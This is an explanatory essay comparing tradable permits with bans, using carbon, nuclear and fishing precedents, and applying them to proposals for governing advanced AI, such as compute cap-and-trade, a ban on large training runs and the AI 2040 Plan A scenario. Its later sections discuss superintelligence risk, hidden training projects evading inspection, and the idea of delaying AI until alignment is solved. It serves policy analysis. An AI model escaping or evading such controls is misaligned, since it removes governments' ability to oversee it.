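The objection about distribution, which Caney and Hepburn accept, also becomes harder to answer. Page worries that poor countries with low emissions could not afford to refuse offers for their permits. In a market for dangerous virus research, a poor country that sold its permits would be paid for giving up its own research but not for the risk it would still face from the buyer's laboratory. It might also have fewer hospitals to treat the victims.

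### Experiments on prices and morals

The best-known evidence that a price can weaken a moral rule comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten centres for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six centres began fining parents 10 shekels (less than $3) for arriving more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents in those centres roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

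The parents may have come to see lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents learned from the small fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late. This second explanation doesn't require the parents' morals to have changed, and it would not apply if a centre could expel the child.

A price can also reduce an activity without weakening the norm against it. In 2002 Ireland introduced a €0.15 charge on plastic shopping bags, and their use fell by about 90 per cent.

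*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) studied people's willingness to harm a third party for money. Participants in Germany could accept €10 and let a laboratory mouse die, or refuse the money and save it. When people decided alone, 46 per cent accepted. When a seller and a buyer bargained over the mouse's life, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In a larger market, 76 per cent of sellers were.

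Later research makes these results look less general. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2023) attributed the decline in moral behaviour to repeating the decision, not to trading. *Competition and Moral Behavior* (Huber and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from 45 experimental designs and more than 18,000 participants. Competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the effect varied considerably between designs.

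Kim tested the effect of permits on public opinion in a representative sample of more than 2,300 Americans. Participants read about malzene, a fictitious new pollutant, and learned that the government had either done nothing, set a mandatory limit for polluters, taxed malzene or introduced a permit market. The permit market did not make malzene pollution seem noticeably less bad than the limit did, and Kim could rule out a drop of more than about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

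People judged lawful polluters more harshly after reading about the permit market. Of that group, 65 per cent thought a company that complied with the rules was morally bad, compared with 44 per cent of those who read about the mandatory limit. Of all participants, 82 per cent thought markets in pollution were wrong. Kim suggests that opposing effects may have cancelled out: people took the mandatory limit as a stronger sign that the government disapproved, but those who read about a tax or permits were more likely to think the government should do more.

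Kim's malzene study did not test a ban, so it cannot show whether selling permits would reduce disapproval when the alternative is a ban. Kim complains that critics often compare permits with a complete ban, even though a mandatory limit also allows some pollution. That complaint is fair when the alternative to a permit is a limit for each firm. Kim also measured opinions after a single description, and notes that attitudes might change with longer exposure.

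### From parents and students to companies and states

Page doubts that experiments on individuals reveal much about firms or countries. Many of the experiments on rewards involved students solving puzzles or children drawing pictures. In one, nursery children who had received a "good player" award for drawing later drew less than those who had not. A reward can drive out a moral motive only if one already exists, and Page thinks firms generally have few moral motives. He also points out that every policy uses incentives of some kind, including the threat of prosecution.

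But companies employ people with moral views. An engineer who thinks a project is wrong may refuse to work on it or report it to the authorities. Under a ban, that engineer has evidence of a crime, but a company with enough permits has done nothing illegal. If permits also made the work seem respectable, fewer people might refuse to do it. These experiments did not measure that effect, and they cannot show how a government would behave if it feared that a rival was about to gain a military advantage.

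Tradable permits can discourage restraint even if nobody's moral views change. Suppose a laboratory decides that an experiment is too dangerous and sells its permit. The buyer can then do an equally risky experiment, so the total risk stays the same. The first laboratory can reduce the total only by cancelling its permit and giving up the money from the sale. Under a ban there are no permits to sell, so a cautious laboratory does not face this loss.

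### How governments came to issue too many permits

Governments often give existing firms free permits to reduce their opposition to a cap. Until 2008, EU rules let member states give away more than 90 per cent of carbon allowances, mostly in proportion to past emissions. According to Page, governments feared that foreign competitors would undercut their industries, so they gave important firms more allowances than the firms were likely to need. In 2005, emissions exceeded allocations in only five countries.

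When official figures confirmed the surplus in spring 2006, the price of an allowance fell from €31 to €11. Firms could not save these allowances for the next phase of the scheme, and by December 2007 the price was €0.03. Power companies had meanwhile raised their own prices to cover the market value of allowances they had received for free. Page cites an estimate that this brought companies in Belgium, France, Germany and the Netherlands an extra €5.3–7.7 billion in the first year.

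The Kyoto Protocol had a similar flaw. It based the limits for Russia and Ukraine on their emissions before their economies collapsed in the 1990s, so they could sell rights to emissions they no longer produced. Page expected them to earn billions of euros from these sales.

If a government gave out permits for dangerous experiments according to past activity, it would reward the laboratories that had run the most. Any laboratory that expected this rule would also have a reason to run more experiments before it took effect.

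### Who gains from a lower cap?

Not every permit holder opposes a lower cap. Suppose again that firms would emit 200 units if permits were free, and 2 fewer for each dollar that a permit costs. One firm receives a tenth of the permits each year, no longer needs them and sells them all:

| Permits issued | Price | What the firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | $25 | $375 |
| 100 | $50 | $500 |
| 50 | $75 | $375 |
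| 0 | None for sale | $0 |

The firm gains from the cut to 100 permits because the price doubles while its share falls by only a third. It loses from later cuts, and a ban would end its permit income. Permits can therefore lead such a firm to support the first cut but oppose the last. Firms that still need permits usually dislike every cut.

Auctions reduce this problem, but they give the government its own financial interest in the activity. EU carbon auctions raised about €39 billion in 2024, revenue that finance ministries would be reluctant to give up. Permit revenue is also disputed in a plan for advanced AI by the research group AI Futures.

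After a ban, firms that can no longer carry out the activity want the government to repeal it, while makers of substitutes want to keep it. If the technology is not yet in use, few firms have equipment or permits to lose, although investors may still expect large profits from it. Issuing permits at that stage would create permit holders who could later oppose a ban.

### Germany's tradable nuclear quotas

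Germany used tradable rights to phase out nuclear power, a technology that could cause a disaster. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce, with a total of about 2,600 terawatt-hours across all reactors. Owners could transfer these quotas from older reactors to newer ones, but they needed the government's approval to transfer them the other way, because officials assumed that older reactors were generally more dangerous.

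The quotas did not stop governments from changing course. In 2010 a new government raised the quotas enough to keep the reactors running for another 12 years on average. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same government withdrew the increase, shut eight reactors and set closing dates for the rest.

The dates left RWE and Vattenfall with quotas from the 2002 law that they could not use. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court upheld most of the new law but ruled that the two companies deserved compensation for some of these quotas. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.4 billion for unused quotas and some wasted investment. The tradable quotas made a faster exit more expensive but did not prevent the industry's closure.

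### Changing the rule when the danger looks different

Whether a government has to compensate permit holders depends partly on how it writes the law. When Congress created the American sulphur dioxide market in 1990, it stated that an allowance was not a property right. But it also wrote the cap into the law, and the cap proved difficult to tighten. After research showed that the pollution was more harmful than expected, EPA tried to make power stations surrender more allowances for each ton, but in 2008 a court ruled that it lacked the authority. Later rules relied on separate limits for each state, and the original allowances became almost worthless.

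New Zealand solved part of the problem in its fisheries. In 1986 it gave fishing companies tradable rights to a fixed tonnage, so the government had to buy rights back if it wanted a smaller catch. Since 1990 each right has been to a percentage of the total allowed catch. If scientists find fewer fish, the government can lower the total, and every holder's tonnage falls automatically. Permits for a dangerous technology could work the same way.

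Carbon markets show that governments can also remove a surplus of permits, though it may take years. A recession after 2008 left the EU with more than 2 billion spare allowances by 2013, and the price stayed below €10 for most of the next five years. The EU replaced national caps with a single one, delayed some auctions and, in 2019, began withdrawing part of the surplus every year. The price passed €80 by the end of 2021, partly because of stricter climate targets and expensive natural gas. In 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion allowances.

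A group of north-eastern American states acted faster. Their carbon market opened in 2009 with a cap far above actual emissions, and in 2014 they cut the cap by 45 per cent, to 91 million tons. They had sold about 90 per cent of their permits at auction, so few firms could claim to be losing free permits. The cut was also easy to accept because it only lowered the cap to about what power stations were already emitting.

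A ban leaves less room for tightening because the permitted amount is already zero. If the danger turns out greater than expected, the government can still widen the definition of the banned activity, lower a threshold or raise the penalty. Relaxing a ban can be much harder. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero and promised to review the decision by 1990. Its scientists later developed a way to calculate cautious catch limits, but the commission has never used it to reopen commercial whaling. Changing the limits takes a three-quarters majority, and many members now oppose whaling on principle. Norway hunts under a formal objection, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

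This resistance to change is useful if the original fear was right but harmful if it was wrong. A government could write a review date into a ban, as a moratorium does, but the whaling commission's missed review shows that a date alone does not force a decision. With a permit system, the greater danger is that the regulator will act too late when new evidence shows the activity is more dangerous. The law could let the regulator suspend all permits at once and state in advance that holders would receive no compensation. Buyers would then pay less for permits and so lose less if the regulator suspended them.

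## How do proposals for advanced AI combine caps and bans?

Proposals for regulating advanced AI range from tradable computing permits to a worldwide halt. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, February 2026) proposes that governments cap the compute used for high-risk training runs and let developers trade permits for it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) would require permits for running AI models rather than for training them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would forbid large training runs in every country.

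The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Companies trade permits for chips and robots, while governments ban dangerous lines of research. The scenario also describes an alternative, Plan S, which is a nearly complete halt.

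| Proposal | What it limits | Where the limit lies | Can holders trade? | Who enforces it | What would change the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute for high-risk training | A total for each period, with no figure given | Yes | A regulator, with random audits and rising penalties | A new cap, or a new safety evaluation of a developer |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power used to run models | Each company's recent computing times an efficiency benchmark | Yes | A governing body, with penalties | Better efficiency across the industry |
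| Scher and colleagues | Training runs, groups of chips and some research | 10^24 operations per run | No | A coalition led by the United States and China | A decision by the coalition |
| Plan A | Chips, robots, dangerous research and, from about 2035, AI ability | Fourfold growth a year for chips and robots | Chips and robots only | The United States, China and their partners | Negotiation, and evidence about safety |
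| Plan S | Nearly all AI research | Close to zero | No | The governments of all major countries | Not specified |

The word "cap" can be misleading in this debate. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a "global compute cap" that was actually a threshold ban. It would have banned every AI system above a set amount of compute, without limiting total compute or issuing permits.

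### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph's regulator would first decide which training runs to include, based on their compute and signs of what the model could do. Independent evaluators would then set a risk weight for each developer. A developer with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the same compute, so spending on security and testing would save it money. Revenue from auctioning the permits could also pay for inspectors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

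Christoph gives no figures, but an example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose one permit covers 10^24 operations at a weight of 1, the regulator issues 60 permits, and every training run uses 10^25 operations. A run with good safeguards has a weight of 1 and needs 10 permits, while a run with poor safeguards has a weight of 3 and needs 30. If the weights are right and a run with good safeguards creates 10 units of danger, a run with poor safeguards creates 30, so the 60 permits allow a total of 60 units however developers trade them.

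Now suppose the evaluators have missed a flaw, and a poorly protected run is really nine times as dangerous as a well-protected one:

| Well-protected runs | Poorly protected runs | Permits used | Danger if the weight of 3 is right | Danger if it should be 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| 0 | 2 | 60 | 60 | 180 |

At the correct weight, one poorly protected run would need 90 permits, more than exist, so the cap would in effect ban such runs. The error makes them legal, and each time careful developers sell enough permits for one, the total danger rises by 60 units. If a permit costs $10 million, the low weight also saves the developer $600 million per run, a strong reason to hide the flaw.

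Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm, that developers might split their work to stay below the threshold, and that governments might misuse the monitoring system for surveillance. He sees permits as one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations and incident reports. He also compares risk-weighted permits to bank capital rules and argues that imperfect pricing is better than none. The German loan records are a reason for caution, because banks underestimated the risk of loans when that reduced the capital they needed.

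Christoph's other precedent is the EU carbon market, where covered emissions have fallen by about 47 per cent despite an early surplus of permits. But a compute regulator might have much less time to correct a wrong weight. To limit the harm from such an error, the regulator could refuse permits to any run above a maximum weight, but Christoph does not propose this.

### Permits to run AI models

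Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce AI's energy use and help universities and small companies compete with the largest developers. Preventing catastrophes is not their main aim, though they think it is dangerous for a few companies to control the most powerful systems. They leave training out of their scheme because they fear that limiting it would damage research. The cap covers only computing for customers, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without a permit.

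In their model, a company chooses an amount of computing, x, to maximise

u(x) = −x^(−k) − ax

The first term represents the AI model's errors, which become smaller as the company uses more computing. The number k affects how quickly they shrink. The second term is the cost of computing at a price of a per unit. Without permits, the best amount is

x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

If permits trade at a price of b per unit, every unit of computing costs an extra b, because the company must either buy a permit or give up the chance to sell one. The best amount becomes

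x* = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The main result follows directly. Since b is greater than zero, the company uses less computing than it would without the permit system.

For example, suppose k is 1 and a is 0.01. The company would use 10 units of computing if it needed no permits, and 5 if permits cost 0.03 each. If it received permits for 8 units, it would sell 3 and end up better off than before the scheme, but if it received permits for only 4, it would buy 1 and end up worse off.

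The proof takes the permit price as given, but the price would depend on how many permits existed. If all companies were alike and each had permits for 8 units of computing, they would all try to sell at 0.03 and nobody would buy, so the price would fall to about 0.006, at which each company would use its 8 units. If each had permits for 10 units or more, the price would be zero and the scheme would not reduce computing.

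The allocation method might also let the total grow. Bornstein and Bedi would give each company free permits equal to its recent computing multiplied by a benchmark for the power needed per operation, with adjustments for some companies. If a company recently used 100 units of computing and the benchmark is 0.8 units of power for each, it receives 80 permits. It can sell 30 of them if it needs only 0.5 units of power per unit of computing, but must buy 20 more if it needs 1 unit. A company that expands its computing will receive more permits later, as American refineries did when they made more leaded petrol. Total power use will then keep rising unless the benchmark falls faster than computing grows.

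A reward for efficiency could even increase the risk of a catastrophe. Bornstein and Bedi use the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of what scarcity can achieve. After American export controls limited its access to advanced chips, DeepSeek developed cheaper ways to train and run its models. Any cap on compute, including Christoph's, would encourage similar discoveries. These would make dangerous models cheaper to train, and a regulator could not withdraw them as it can withdraw a permit.

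### A ban on large training runs

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones above the limit.

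The agreement would also forbid anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip achieves 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations but only 18 days to reach 10^22. A small unmonitored group of chips could therefore carry out a run that legally required approval.

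Developers could train more capable models within a compute limit as algorithms improved, so the agreement would also restrict research into better training methods, as well as research that could help developers evade inspection. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could adjust its thresholds. The two countries would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined, and could impose sanctions on those that refused. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years if only the United States and China paused.

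Scher and colleagues accept that a ban is not usually the best way to regulate a dangerous technology. They make an exception for superintelligence because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and because neither developers nor regulators know how to make such a system safe. If they are right, no number of permits would be safe. Christoph's evaluators could not solve this by giving careful developers a lower weight, because even careful developers would not know which safeguards worked.

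Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the ban would have major drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. The halt could last for decades. They also say that the ban does not yet have enough political support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for a similar prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely, and strong public support.

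### Could governments allow AI now and ban it later?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to impose such a ban. Barnett co-wrote the agreement and starts from its design. He identifies 15 developments that would make the agreement harder to enforce, and considers four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse.

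A government that refuses to let foreign inspectors in could later change its mind, but chips that have spread to many hidden sites would be difficult to recover. Barnett thinks some developments are almost impossible to undo, including better algorithms and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

Training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it afterwards. The largest publicly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a company trained a dangerous model, inspectors could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Regulators would then have to monitor even small groups of chips.

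This is a serious objection to starting with permits and switching to a ban when the danger becomes clear. Cancelling a permit would stop the next training run but would not remove existing models. By then, more people might also depend on AI and oppose restrictions, which is another of Barnett's 15 developments. He thinks the point of no return may be impossible to recognise in advance, so he cannot say how long governments have.

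Barnett recommends relatively cheap measures now that would keep the option of a ban open. These need not commit a government to a halt, because slowing or steering AI would require largely the same system as stopping it. A regulator could therefore track chips and monitor data centres before deciding whether to issue permits for training or forbid it.

### How Plan A would work

Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the aims of Plan A as slowing AI research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. In the plan's scenario, somebody would have built superintelligence in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. The two countries lead a group that monitors large data centres and confines AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, where companies need permits for new robots and chips.

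Accounts of the growth limit differ. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the scenario as capping the growth of robot and compute production at fourfold a year. Rodriguez and Cox, in a podcast summary, give a limit of one doubling a year. The quotation is better evidence because it gives the scenario's own words. After five years, fourfold growth would multiply annual production by 1,024, while doubling would multiply it by 32.

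Under the quoted version, the American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots, plus chips equivalent to 5 billion H100s. The chip limit is about 250 times the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips in the world today, although those chips vary in power. The cap would slow industrial growth but still allow an enormous expansion. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, a fourfold rise in computing over a year would have the effect of a 12-fold rise. Plan A therefore has to slow the improvement of algorithms as well.

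Robot permits cost around $200,000 each in the scenario. Governments auction them and pay the proceeds to citizens, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. If the United States sold permits for all 80 million robots at that price, it would raise $16 trillion, roughly enough to cover the scenario's 2032 dividend of $45,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

The dividend would give voters a reason to support the permit system, but also a financial interest in the level of the cap. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario, so most families would notice a cut in the dividend.

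The scenario also considers ordinary computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, argues that nobody could secretly gather 5 to 10 per cent of the world's computers to train a forbidden model. If production of consumer chips seemed likely to roughly double, governments might have to cap it and let companies trade permits. They could also require consumer chips to be unsuitable for AI training, or exempt such chips from the cap.

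### How Plan A would ban research

Plan A uses permits for physical goods and bans for dangerous ideas. One of its authors, replying to readers of *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, called cap-and-trade the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate AI, but added that such a system was harder to design for improvements in algorithms. A government can count robots and retire a permit after use, but it cannot take back a better training method once a researcher has learned it.

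Governments would decide what to ban through what the plan calls "total research transparency". *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that roughly anything one AI researcher could see would be visible to everyone. If one government disliked a line of research, it would raise it with the others, who might agree to ban it. The project's own *AI 2040 transparency plan* treats a US–China deal that does not depend on trust as fundamental to the proposal.

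In one example, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that could learn on the job from small amounts of data. Researchers around the world notice, and a debate begins about whether the economic benefits justify the danger. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling such disputes short of destroying each other's computers. This is a large omission, because the two countries could easily disagree about research that helped one more than the other. A cap needs less ongoing negotiation, since the governments can agree on a number and let companies divide it.

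Around 2035, when AI can match the best human experts at almost every task, the governments almost completely stop making it more capable. They use the time to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In the scenario, dependable lie detectors for AI arrive in 2037 and a mature science of alignment in 2038. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. They also report that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, does not expect people to solve these problems in time.

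### Krier's objections

Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, published nine objections to Plan A. He described it as central planning, in which a small elite would decide what research to permit, limit computing and robots worldwide, and create artificial scarcity for the state to profit from. AI Futures replied that private companies would still compete, that regulators would ban only the most dangerous methods, and that outsiders could examine the evidence for each ban. In discussion with readers, the author who had defended cap-and-trade conceded that Plan A would involve governments in AI more than they are now.

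Both descriptions are partly right. A permit market lets companies decide who uses each chip or robot, but governments still choose the total. Plan A's research bans give governments much more detailed control than a cap does.

Krier also feared that monitoring data centres and shutting down computing would give states new tools for repression. He argued that the plan's inspections are meant to catch countries that break the agreement, but would not prevent governments from abusing their powers. AI Futures answered that the American president can already interfere with AI companies through emergency production powers and export controls, and that monitoring would let the public and other countries see what the government sees. A reader objected that using those powers now is politically damaging and that the government might lose in court. Plan A would make the monitoring routine, so pointing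 to existing powers does not fully answer Krier's concern.

Krier doubted that American output would grow by 50 per cent in 2032, or that permit revenue could provide the equivalent of $1 million a year for each American by 2035. AI Futures said he had not engaged with its detailed arguments for rapid growth. The permit system depends on the forecast of rapid growth. If robot production would only have tripled without a cap, a limit of fourfold growth would change nothing, permits would be almost worthless and there would be no dividend. The research bans would not depend on the permit price.

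Krier also argued that forcing companies to publish their algorithms would remove the reward for inventing them. AI Futures agreed but considered this an advantage, because discoveries can't be reversed and are hard to keep secret from hidden projects. Caps on compute encourage companies to develop more efficient algorithms, and mandatory publication would partly solve this problem because a company would gain little from a method its rivals could copy immediately. But publication would also help a hidden project that had enough chips. One AI Futures author said the plan could still work with less transparency.

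Krier preferred trial and error, with special precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons. He said that pausing at GPT-2, an early language model, would have left people knowing much less about AI. AI Futures replied that Plan A allows development to continue until AI is about as capable as people can control, and gives them ten more years to experiment. That answers the GPT-2 example well, but the plan requires governments to recognise that limit before companies pass it.

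He also called the plan politically naive, particularly about China. AI Futures expects China to agree because China is behind the United States and would do badly if the race continued. AI Futures accepted one criticism of a proposed tax on AI persuasion and asked for better ideas. Some readers thought its reply had treated ordinary disagreements as misrepresentations.

### What if the agreement collapses?

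*Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the researcher Tom Davidson on a different problem. If the agreement collapsed, the chips built up over years under it could act as "dry tinder", because countries would race to build superintelligence with far more computing power than they would otherwise have had. If a shortage of chips would have prevented AI from rapidly improving itself, Plan A could create that danger.

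The review replies that the speed of such a race may matter less than how much researchers know about alignment when it begins. Plan A would give them more time to learn. But that time helps only if safety research advances enough to offset the extra computing, and nobody can measure that yet. Davidson's objection applies especially to a cap that allows fourfold growth. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would avoid most of the problem by stopping large training runs and keeping chips under inspection, but it would rule out safety research on more capable systems.

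The plan includes a threat to destroy computing if a country breaks the deal. In the scenario, Chinese data centres are in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, so each side can destroy the other's. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this could make a crisis more dangerous. A country might attack first, seize the data centres or act on a false alarm because it feared losing its own. Nuclear deterrence is more stable when each side's weapons can survive an attack, but these data centres would be designed to be easy to destroy.

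The permit system could also delay an agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the robot cap would be the hardest part to negotiate, because countries would have to agree on what counts as a robot and how to divide the total. A limit based on population would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to one based on the number of robots each country already had. The review suggests leaving robots out of the main agreement and dealing with them a year or two later.

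### Is Plan S safer?

Plan S would ban AI research in all major countries. Its authors expect the work to become as unacceptable among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress to become at least ten times slower. *Plan A by AI 2040* doubts that a ban and a taboo would be enough, and expects governments to need intrusive surveillance, partly because forbidden AI research would be hard to distinguish from ordinary computer science.

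Hidden projects would also be more dangerous under Plan S. A secret group of 100,000 chips would be tiny compared with the computing Plan A allows, but it might be the most powerful AI project in the world if everyone else had stopped. Compared with Plan A, safety under Plan S therefore depends more on finding a few illegal systems and less on controlling many powerful legal ones.

Some readers wanted stricter research bans than Plan A contains. In the discussion of the AI Futures announcement, one reader argued that a more efficient algorithm might allow superintelligence on modest hardware, whatever governments did about large data centres. This reader wanted governments to restrict the publication of AI research and eventually close AI companies. An author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter measures if people supported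 them. The author also said Plan S might be better than Plan A.

Another participant pointed out a weakness in the reader's proposal. If American and Chinese officials shared a powerful algorithm and kept it from everyone else, each government could run it without the other knowing. The ban would protect against companies and criminals but leave both governments strongly tempted to cheat.

A contributor to the project preferred a version of Plan A with much tighter limits on chip supply and fewer attempts to stop improvements in algorithms, and guessed that it could often gain 15 to 30 years. This version would rely more on what inspectors can count and less on judgements about dangerous research. The time gained would depend on how far algorithms can improve when chips are scarce, an uncertainty that affects every compute cap.

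### What governments have adopted

As of late 2026, no government is known to have adopted tradable permits for AI compute, models or robots. Existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act and California's AI law, use compute thresholds mainly to decide which developers have extra duties. The AI Act also bans some AI uses, such as some social scoring, but neither law bans training above its threshold or limits total compute.

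American export controls have come closer to rationing compute, because they restrict which advanced chips companies can sell to China. They are meant to protect the American lead, and Bornstein and Bedi describe them as loosening. The controls do not limit how much compute American companies may use, and they give China no allowance to sell or save.

The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 sets no limit on training, chips or research.
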